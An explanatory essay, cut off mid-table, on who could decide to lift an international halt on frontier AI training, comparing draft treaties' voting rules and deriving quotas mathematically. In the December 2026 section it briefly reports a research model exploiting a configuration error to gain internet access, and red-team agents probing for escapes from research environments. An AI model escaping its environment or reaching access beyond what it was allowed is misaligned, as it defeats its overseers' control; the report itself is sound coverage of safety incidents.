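# Who decides when an international halt on AI development ends: voting rules and authority

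## What would an international AI halt be, and what does it mean to lift one?

An international halt on AI development would be an agreement among states not to train AI systems above a set scale. It would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and people could keep using existing systems. No such agreement appears to be in force. Several researchers have drafted or sketched one, focusing mostly on the restrictions. Finke writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that the mechanism for weakening or ending the agreement "has received little attention". States that stop training would eventually have to decide whether to start again, and it would help them to settle beforehand who decides and how many of them must agree.

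### What a halt would restrict

Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a treaty can set its limit in the same unit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose two training thresholds. They would ban every new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out new runs of a size that developers had already reached by 2025. The ban's threshold is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

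Inspectors cannot measure FLOP from outside a building, but they can look for chips. The draft would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict some research, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. The ban would cover work that would defeat the inspectors' methods and work that leads towards superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

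Scher and colleagues want states to agree to a halt because people could lose control of such systems altogether. Many experts, they write, put the chance of this danger ending in human extinction at around 10%. They expect that governments unmoved by this could still support a halt out of concern about biological weapons, mass unemployment or a breakdown of military deterrence. A state that wants to slow down also has a reason to want its rivals bound, since they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They concede that a halt has drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspections leak secrets.

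These motives also affect how governments decide whether to end a halt. A government that joined because it feared the technology will ask whether training has become safe, while one that feared a rival will ask who would be ahead when training resumes. Finke says that signatories must agree on the reason for a halt, as well as on the limit itself, to judge whether it has achieved its purpose.

### Raising, exempting, ending, leaving

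In the broad sense, lifting a halt means any decision that loosens it. In a relaxation, the states raise the training threshold for everyone, say from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Finke imagines a series of such increases, and notes that a large enough one would amount to ending the agreement. An exemption leaves the threshold in place but permits one named project, perhaps a laboratory under joint supervision, to exceed it. Termination ends the agreement and everyone's obligations under it. It would probably also end the inspections and the tracking of chips, which states could not rebuild quickly if they changed their minds.

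Withdrawal is different because it needs no collective decision. One state lawfully leaves, usually after a notice period, and the halt still binds the rest. But if the United States or China left, the others might see little point in staying.

None of these steps is fully reversible. States that raise the threshold can lower it again, but they cannot untrain a model built in the meantime.

A halt can also loosen without any decision. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable system each year, as Finke and Scher et al. both point out. Research restrictions might slow this. Without them, the states would have to lower the threshold from time to time to keep the halt equally strict, and a decision rule that makes every change difficult would make this one difficult too.

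Existing treaties offer little guidance on how to word a termination clause. Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mainly cover states that want to leave before the goal has been reached. If a halt treaty said nothing about termination, general treaty law would fill much of the gap. Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties end a treaty as its own provisions allow, or at any time if all of them consent. Without a termination clause, ending the halt treaty would therefore generally require every party's consent.

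### The four parts of a decision rule

Any rule for lifting a halt has to settle who votes and whom the result binds. It also has to set a quota, which is the number or share of votes needed to adopt a decision, and a default outcome, which is whatever stays or comes into force if the voters reach no decision.

Suppose ten states belong to a halt. Seven want to lift it and three want to keep it, and everyone votes accordingly. The table shows the result under three quotas, both for a halt that continues until the states vote to lift it and for one that expires unless they vote to renew it.

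| Quota | Votes needed | Halt continues by default | Halt expires by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 of 10 | Lifted | Expires |
| Three-quarters | 8 of 10 | Stays | Expires |
| Consensus | No objection | Stays | Expires |

Seven votes are enough for a majority but not for three-quarters, which takes eight of the ten. Consensus means that no member formally objects, so any one of the three states that want to keep the halt could block a decision to lift it. In the last column, the halt expires unless it is renewed, so those three states must find the votes, and they fail under every quota. If instead seven states want to keep the halt and three want to end it, it still expires under a three-quarters quota for renewal. A negotiator who focused on the quota and ignored the default could therefore end up with the opposite of what she wanted.

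The exact wording of the voting rule also matters. If the three reluctant states abstain instead of voting against lifting the halt, there is consensus for lifting it. A requirement of three-quarters of votes cast is also met, because all seven votes are in favour. A requirement of three-quarters of all members is not, because only seven of the ten members voted in favour.

The choice of voters can override all of this. If only the two members with the most chips have a vote and both want to resume, the views of the other eight do not count. Lifting a halt permits training but does not require it. If seven members vote to lift the halt and three vote against, those three need not train anything, but they lose the assurance that the other seven will not. If training is still dangerous, their own restraint does not protect them.

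### Two errors, and two ends of an agreement

States can make two errors in deciding when to lift a halt. They can lift it while training is still too dangerous (premature resumption) or keep it after training has become safe enough (needless delay). Finke expects pressure towards both. Companies with money at stake would work to meet the formal conditions for relaxing the halt, whether or not doing so served the purpose of those conditions, and other actors might spend resources on keeping the agreement in place after it was no longer needed.

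The basic argument for requiring more than a bare majority to lift a halt is that lifting it too early could be irreversible. If the worst fears about AI are right, nobody would be left to vote again. States that keep a halt for too long forgo medicines and economic growth, possibly a great deal of both, but they can still vote to lift it at the next meeting.

Delay is also dangerous, so the argument for a very high quota is not decisive. Finke warns that signatories become more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A government that is convinced the halt is no longer needed, but is blocked year after year by a few others, may cheat or withdraw. Training would then resume without a common decision and perhaps without safeguards. A very high quota therefore reduces the risk of lifting the halt by mistake, but may make the agreement more likely to break down.

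Imposing a halt and lifting one are different kinds of decision, so the fact that every member agreed to stop does not mean that every member should have to agree to restart. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so each government decides for itself whether to join. Lifting the halt is a decision that the members take together about an obligation they all already have. Requiring unanimity to impose a halt makes one harder to get, which favours continued training, while requiring it to lift a halt makes the halt harder to end.

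Membership may change between the start of a halt and the decision to lift it. Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China and aim for global participation, but 150 governments probably cannot reach consensus the way two can. The evidence changes too. States would impose a halt largely because they did not know whether further training was safe, and would lift it based on a claim that someone had shown it was. That claim might well come from a company or government that stood to gain from lifting the halt.

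### The position in December 2026

The best-known call for a prohibition, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, includes a partial rule for ending it. Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement, which, as Scher and colleagues quote it, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would continue by default until both conditions were met, but the Statement does not specify who would judge this, who would vote on lifting the ban or how many votes would be needed. It is also unclear whether there would still be a consensus if, say, a tenth of specialists dissented, or which country's public would have to be persuaded. Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the British House of Lords, repeated both conditions in his February 2026 article *Why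 we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which urged the United Kingdom to lead the way to an international moratorium but also did not specify who would judge whether they had been met.

Calls for restraint on AI multiplied in the autumn. During the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reported both on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, and called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Senator Bernie Sanders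 plans to reintroduce a bill with similar aims in January. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the bill would make companies suspend advanced work until regulators had set safety requirements, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Although the bill is national, it does specify that the suspension would end through the regulators' action.

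The leading companies want something looser. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argued for slowing it and for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew, and that "society" would have to decide how far, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. This approach would relax the limits gradually but, like the Statement, it doesn't identify a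 body that could vote to do so.

No agreement between governments limits AI training. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference may mean little, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Both texts mention exchanging views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits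 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. On present positions, one of the two governments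 that any halt would most need opposes the idea.

There were two cases in 2026 of a company stopping or postponing its own frontier training. In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments, and repaired the flaws they found. By its own account, OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but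 they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that either group had a say in the restart.

On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as a precaution and not in response to an incident. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes his promise to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by then. OpenAI kept its training off until it judged its repairs sufficient, whereas Anthropic will begin training in January unless it decides otherwise. In both cases the developer alone decides, and the decision binds only that developer.

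A company that pauses on its own also bears the competitive disadvantage alone. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI spoke of a "real competitive cost" and complained that it could not tell whether its rivals kept to comparable standards. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such pressure would probably keep pauses short. Both pauses have been short so far, but this is weak evidence of that effect, because OpenAI's repairs may have needed only 11 days and Anthropic has yet to make its January decision.

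## What do the draft AI agreements say about who can lift the halt?

Three drafts set out very different rules for how states could loosen or end a halt. Under the first, six governments could be enough to raise the training threshold. Under the second, neither the United States nor China could raise it over the other's objection. Under the third, the halt would run for five years, and continuing it would require some agreement among the parties. Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote all three, and a loose phrase in one of them may be unintentional.

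### A majority of fifteen

The earliest is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared in September 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, would run inspections and propose changes to the technical rules, including the training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. An Executive Council of 15 states would accept or reject those proposals. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would each have a seat, and a conference of all the parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms.

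The Council has 24 hours to look for consensus on a proposed change. If it finds none, each member gets one vote, and the change passes with a majority of those present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds of the 15 members, so if only ten attend and all of them vote, six votes are enough. If all 15 vote, it takes eight. Abstentions usually don't count under such a rule, so if three of the ten abstained, four votes would be enough.

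The permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto. The ten elected members are enough for a quorum, so six of them could raise the threshold at a meeting that neither the United States nor China attended. The halt is unlikely to end this way, since the states with the most chips have the most to gain from a higher threshold. It seems more likely that one of the two leading powers would want to resume while the other objected. At a full meeting, the country that wanted to resume would need seven other votes.

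The Director-General is a stronger safeguard than the quota. The Council votes on what the Secretariat proposes, so a Director-General who thinks training is still dangerous can prevent a vote by proposing nothing. Appointing or recalling a Director-General takes two-thirds of the Council, so a bare majority could not install someone more willing to propose lifting the halt.

However, the Director-General also has an emergency power to change the threshold immediately where inaction poses a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This power was presumably meant for lowering the threshold, but the wording also allows the Director-General to raise it, for example because a hostile state outside the treaty seemed close to superintelligence. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed would need only about 23 days to finish a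 run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ban's limit. The resulting model would still exist after the threshold went back down.

A single medical or self-driving project can exceed the threshold under supervision only if the Director-General considers it safe and two-thirds of the Council agree, but raising the threshold for everyone takes only a majority. There seems to be little reason to make an exemption harder to get than a general increase, and doing so weakens the two-thirds rule, because states that narrowly failed to win an exemption could push for a higher threshold instead.

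Ending the ban on superintelligence itself would require amending the treaty, which has no expiry date. A third of the parties must first support considering the amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it counts as accepted after 90 days unless a party rejects it.

The treaty does not specify how far the Council could raise the threshold without an amendment. Amendments are required for "fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article, which would presumably include raising the threshold to 10³⁰ FLOP but might not include raising it to 10²⁶. A party that thought the Council had exceeded its authority would have to take its complaint to the Council.

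### Two governments together

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the agreement whose thresholds the previous section described. They kept much of the book treaty's wording but replaced its governance structure. The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and makes its own decisions by consensus. Each member can also veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body, which does the Secretariat's work. The other parties have no vote. They may recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

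Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for such a small council. The first is that the United States and China are far ahead in AI, no agreement could work without them, and they would have an outsized say whatever the text said. The second is that the agreement is quicker to change when fewer states have to consent, which matters because a new algorithm can make an old threshold too high. Scher and colleagues leave room for more members but do not say which states those should be, since the other large powers would negotiate for whatever suited their interests.

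The argument from speed applies only while the two governments agree. When they disagree, reaching consensus can take longer than getting a majority vote among fifteen members, and each new Council member would add another veto.

The articles are also unclear on whether both governments must approve raising the threshold, or whether it can be raised as long as neither objects. Article IV lets the Technical Body modify the thresholds by the process in Article III, under which it proposes changes that either member can veto. Article XIV repeats that such changes are subject to the Council's veto. This suggests that explicit approval is not needed, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 likewise has the Technical Body updating thresholds as needed unless a member vetoes the change. Yet in their commentary on Article XIV, Scher and colleagues write that relaxing the thresholds requires consensus in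 the Council, and they count this as a protection against short-term pressure.

The emergency procedure adds to the confusion. As in the book treaty, the Director-General can change a threshold for 30 days, after which the change needs the Council's approval. If ordinary changes took effect unless the Council vetoed them, urgent changes would face a stricter test than ordinary ones. The drafters may have treated approval and the absence of a veto as the same thing.

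A right to veto and a requirement of consent are nearly equivalent for two attentive governments, since either government can stop a change under both rules. The difference matters when a government is divided or distracted. Suppose the Technical Body raises the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP while officials in Washington are still arguing about whether that is safe. The change would take effect under a veto rule, but a consent rule would block it until they agreed. A veto rule also suits a leader who would rather not sign the decision. And because the articles set no deadline for a veto, a laboratory could not be sure when it might start work under the new threshold. Negotiators could fix most of this by adding a sentence that allows the threshold to be lowered unless a government objects, but requires both governments to sign before it is raised.

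The MIRI agreement changes the book treaty's approval rule for individual training runs. Under the book treaty, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days. The MIRI agreement requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to both approve such a run in writing.

Raising the threshold would not make superintelligence legal. Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence by any means, or to permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whether or not it would want to. The agreement would therefore still prohibit a system this capable even if researchers proved it harmless. The Technical Body has power over definitions and methods for carrying out the later articles, but changing the agreement's purpose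 requires an amendment.

That amendment is much easier to pass than in the book treaty. The Council circulates the text to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree. MIRI therefore made the threshold harder to raise than in the earlier draft, because raising it requires two particular governments rather than any six on the Council. It also made the ban easier to end, because that requires two governments rather than all of them.

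Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt. These might include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. But the list is in the explanatory report, not the articles, so the two governments could lift the halt with none of the conditions met or keep it with all of them met. Scher and colleagues also foresee a worse ending, under the same voting rule, in which leaders suspect that somebody is secretly building superintelligence and have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

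### A five-year term

Finke's proposal of July 2026 would postpone setting the conditions for relaxing the halt, because good ones are difficult to write now. The halt would last five years, and in that time the parties would set up a new organisation to propose the conditions. These would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the halt by two years or terminate it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw on four months' notice.

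The organisation proposes the conditions, and the parties decide whether to accept them. Finke expects some governments to fear AI more than others, and he wants the parties to agree so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict. In his scenario the parties are China and the members of NATO, 33 states in all. If agreement among so many looks unlikely, he would let the treaty name a smaller group whose consent is enough, though he does not suggest which states should be in it.

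His recommendation does not cover the case where the parties agree neither on the conditions nor on an extension. Since he writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", it would presumably lapse. A requirement of unanimity would then favour whichever state most wanted to resume, because that state could reject both the conditions and the extension and wait for the agreement to end. Under the MIRI agreement, by contrast, the halt continues if a government refuses everything.

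Finke would leave the conditions for relaxing the restrictions to be decided later, following the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose parties committed to research before they were sure enough to commit to specific measures. Unlike the convention, his proposal would impose restrictions from the first day, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. Waiting to set the conditions would let the parties see how safety research fared under the halt before they decided what to require of it.

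Finke compared seven approaches by four criteria, which he ranked in the order accuracy, preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom an approach leaves a government that changes its mind about AI. Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that the condition holds, and precedent is how well the approach has worked in other treaties. He ranked them on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it.

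| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
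| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research together with society's ability to cope, does well on accuracy, but Finke says how to measure it is an open problem. A time limit does badly because a date carries no information about safety. Companies confident that the halt would expire could also spend the five years getting ready to scale up. If the halt can end only once a global AI project exists, and the treaty names a state that has to take part, that state can prolong the halt by staying out.

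These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. The "medium" rating for the accuracy of an incident-free period seems generous, since Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the halt could cause incidents on purpose, and that a quiet period under restrictions gives little evidence about training without them. His text rates precedent as low for having no condition at all, but his table rates it as medium. His recommendation combines a time limit, which scores lowest on accuracy, with conditions specified later, which he could not score. Its accuracy would depend almost entirely on the conditions the new organisation managed to write in five years.

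None of the treaties in his survey sets criteria for its own end, but some have a procedure for it. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year limit, with five-year extensions by agreement, which is close to his own design. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed any one party to give notice after about 14 years, without a reason, and the treaty would then end for all parties within two years. Japan eventually gave that notice.

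### Permanent bans and open endings

Finke cites Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who argued in 2023 that certain kinds of AI should never be permitted. A treaty based on this view would contain no condition for lifting the ban, so in practice the ban could end only if all the parties consented.

Some restrictions are better suited to being permanent than others. A limit on training compute is an indirect measure of danger, and it will be wrong whenever a large model is safe or a small one is dangerous. Finke suggests that a ban on dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help or carry out cyberattacks on its own, might never need relaxing. But nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that a determined developer could not get around. States could in principle combine a permanent ban on dangerous capabilities with a temporary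 cap on compute, and they would then need a rule for lifting only the cap.

Other proposals focus on how to start and maintain a halt. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap on training compute and an international consortium to carry out advanced research under joint control. The consortium would in effect have a standing exemption from the cap, which might make a vote on lifting the cap less urgent because the most important work would continue inside the consortium. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposed preventing the development of superintelligence for 20 years. That sets a date by which governments must decide what happens next, but they would still need a rule for making the decision.

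Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. According to a summary by the Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit where two of the three work, training above a compute threshold would continue under strict oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks became unacceptable. Presumably the institutes would also lift the pause once they judged the risk acceptable again, without a vote by governments. How easily they could lift it would then depend on how the network makes joint decisions. If a pause needed the continuing support of every institute, any one of them could end it by withdrawing its support.

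The most recent proposal, published by more than two dozen researchers in early October 2026, is a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the plan, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, where Holliday put the length at "maybe 10 years". Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in a newspaper column, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. In the English version in Mint, they add that scientists might use training chips for declared research in internationally governed preserves, and that whether to pause at all is for policymakers to decide. The column does not discuss who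 would end the pause.

Under this design, once the old training chips were gone, a vote to lift the halt would have little effect until factories had produced new ones. That delay would give governments some time to reconsider, and the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines could slow the restart whether or not they had a vote. The MIRI agreement, by contrast, leaves the chips running in monitored buildings, so a laboratory could begin training on the day the two governments agreed to lift the halt.

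### Does the MIRI agreement have an exit plan?

Critics of the MIRI agreement complain that it sets out how to halt AI development but not how to resume it. Many of them favour what they call a controlled takeoff, in which states would first gain joint control over AI development and then let it continue slowly, using each generation of systems to help make the next one safe. They object to a halt that could last decades mainly because governments would have all that time to pull out, and because its restrictions on research would slow the work that might justify lifting it.

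Defenders reply that the agreement does provide a way to end the halt, because its council can change the rules. The council could start approving larger training runs once developers produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. Defenders add that anything more specific would be guesswork today, and that later officials will know more. The critics answer that a council approving development case by case would be doing what the critics propose, so the drafters should prepare for it now.

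Scher and colleagues defend the length of the halt on other grounds. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last for decades even if leaders later decide that a shorter halt will do. They also doubt that AI systems could safely do the alignment research themselves, because a system capable enough to help might already be too dangerous to trust. Much of the disagreement over when to end the halt is about whether AI systems could safely do this research, and a voting rule cannot settle that question.

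The defenders are right about procedure, since the two governments could lift the halt whenever they agreed to. The critics have a better case about evidence. The Technical Body can test the models that the agreement permits and use the results to revise the thresholds, but tests on models below 10²⁴ FLOP may reveal little about much larger ones. Nobody is assigned to work out what would count as a sufficient safety case. Finke's new organisation would have roughly that task, and MIRI could adopt such an organisation without adopting his five-year limit.

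The speed of the restart also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused during an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. The paper itself models a single laboratory that pauses for a year while its compute keeps growing. Pausing at the start avoids about seven times as much risk later as it adds by waiting, but a pause that starts after about month 13 adds more risk than it avoids. The result for the early pause assumes that danger rises only in proportion to speed. If danger rose more steeply, a faster catch-up could undo the benefit. One laboratory is a poor guide to a worldwide halt, but the same mechanism could apply. Raising the threshold in small steps might help, but none of the three drafts limits how far a single decision can raise it.

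| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 15-state council, on a proposal from the Secretariat | United States and China | All parties or a named group, on a proposal from a new organisation |
| Raising the training threshold | Majority of those voting; six votes at the bare quorum | Both consent, or neither vetoes (the text is unclear) | Parties agree on conditions, then the conditions are met |
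| Exempting one project | Two-thirds of the council, if the Director-General considers it safe | Technical Body, unless either state vetoes | No separate rule |
| Ending the whole halt | Acceptance by every party | Consensus of the two | Parties may terminate after five years |
| If there is no decision | Halt continues | Halt continues | Halt appears to lapse after five years |
| Conditions for lifting | None in the articles | Suggested in the report, none in the articles | Organisation proposes them within five years |

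## How large a majority should lifting require?

The drafts set their quotas without calculating them. A calculation is possible if the voters are all trying to answer the same factual question, whether training has become safe, and the only problem is that each may be wrong. Mathematicians have studied committees of this kind since the Marquis de Condorcet did so in 1785. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) extended the theory to decisions where one mistake does more harm than the other, as would be the case for states deciding whether to lift a halt.

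### Deriving the quota

Suppose n governments vote on lifting the halt. Each has probability p of judging correctly, whether training is in fact safe or dangerous, and their errors are independent. Before the vote, the probability that resuming training is safe is π. R is the harm from lifting the halt too early divided by the harm from keeping it too long, so R = 100 means that lifting it too early would be a hundred times worse.

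If p is 0.7, a government votes yes 70% of the time when training is safe and 30% of the time when it is dangerous. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3, and each no vote divides them by the same number. A yes and a no cancel out, so all that matters is how far the yes votes are ahead. With k yes votes the lead is 2k − n, and the odds that resumption is safe are

π/(1 − π) × (p/(1 − p))^(2k − n)

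Lifting the halt has the lower expected cost when these odds are greater than R. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the rule: lift only if

k > n/2 + [ln R + ln((1 − π)/π)] / [2 ln(p/(1 − p))]

This rule starts from half the votes and adds a margin. The margin grows with the harm that resuming too early would cause and with prior doubt about safety, and it shrinks as the voters become more reliable. The rule is Nitzan and Paroush's fourth corollary, which covers members of equal skill, in different notation. Their full theorem also covers unequal skill by giving more weight to the votes of better judges. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) later generalised several of these results.

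The table shows how many yes votes a council of 15 (the size in the book treaty) needs if safety and danger are equally likely before the vote (π = 0.5).

| How often each government is right | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 11 | 14 | Even 15 is not enough |
| 70% | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 80% | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The majority required depends more on how reliable the voters are than on the exact value of R. If governments are right 70% of the time, raising R from 100 to 1,000 adds one vote to the number needed to lift the halt. Keeping R at 100 but lowering their reliability to 60% adds three votes.

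When each government is right 60% of the time and R = 1,000, even a unanimous vote of 15 governments doesn't justify lifting the halt. The vote puts the odds of safety at about 438 to 1, but the loss from lifting wrongly is a thousand times the loss from waiting, so the expected loss from lifting is still more than twice that from waiting. Under Nitzan and Paroush's sixth corollary, the decision maker in such a case should not bother to consult the experts, because no combination of their answers would change the decision. A unanimous vote would be enough if better testing made each government right 62% of the time, if safety research had already raised π to 70%, or if 18 equally reliable governments voted.

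Even when a strict quota is the best available, it can often keep the halt in place when training is safe. At 70% reliability, a simple majority of the 15 would wrongly lift the halt 5% of the time when training was dangerous. A quota of 11 cuts this to about one time in 1,500, but when training is safe it lifts the halt only 52% of the time, compared with 95% for a simple majority. With R = 100, the expected loss under the higher quota is still about a ninth of that under a simple majority.

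Because only the lead matters, the best quota is a smaller share of the membership in a larger body. A council of 15 would need 11 votes, or 73%, but a body of 150 with the same reliability and the same R would need only 78, or 52%. A three-quarters rule that suited the council would be far too strict for 150 governments, if all 150 decided independently.

The voting rules in the existing drafts also look weak under the formula. At the book treaty's bare quorum, six votes to four is enough, which is a lead of two. The agreement of the United States and China under the MIRI draft is also a lead of two. At 70% reliability and even prior odds, a lead of two puts the odds of safety at only 5.4 to 1. The United States and China may well be better judges than most governments, but each would have to be right 91% of the time for their two votes to justify lifting the halt at R = 100. However, both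 drafts require a technical body to propose the change first, which should raise π before anyone votes. If 95% of its proposals were sound, a lead of two would be just enough, though most of the protection would then come from the technical body.

### Shared mistakes

The least realistic assumption here is that governments judge independently. Fifteen governments would probably read the same safety reports, perhaps all based on tests that one laboratory designed, and a flaw in those tests could mislead them all.

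*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how much a small chance of this can matter. In its example, a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred is contaminated, and a contaminated pot tests "British" 90% of the time wherever it came from. The first few "British" results make a British origin more likely, but after five in a row, each further one makes it less likely, because such a long run suggests contamination.

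A test that is wrong 30% of the time is like a government that is right 70% of the time, so the same numbers apply to the council. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes each government vote yes with 90% probability, whether or not yes is the right answer.

| Yes votes out of 15 | Odds of safety, independent mistakes | Odds of safety, 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
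| 10 | 69 to 1 | 67 to 1 |
| 11 | 377 to 1 | 216 to 1 |
| 12 | 2,050 to 1 | 124 to 1 |
| 13 | 11,000 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 14 | 61,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 15 | 331,000 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

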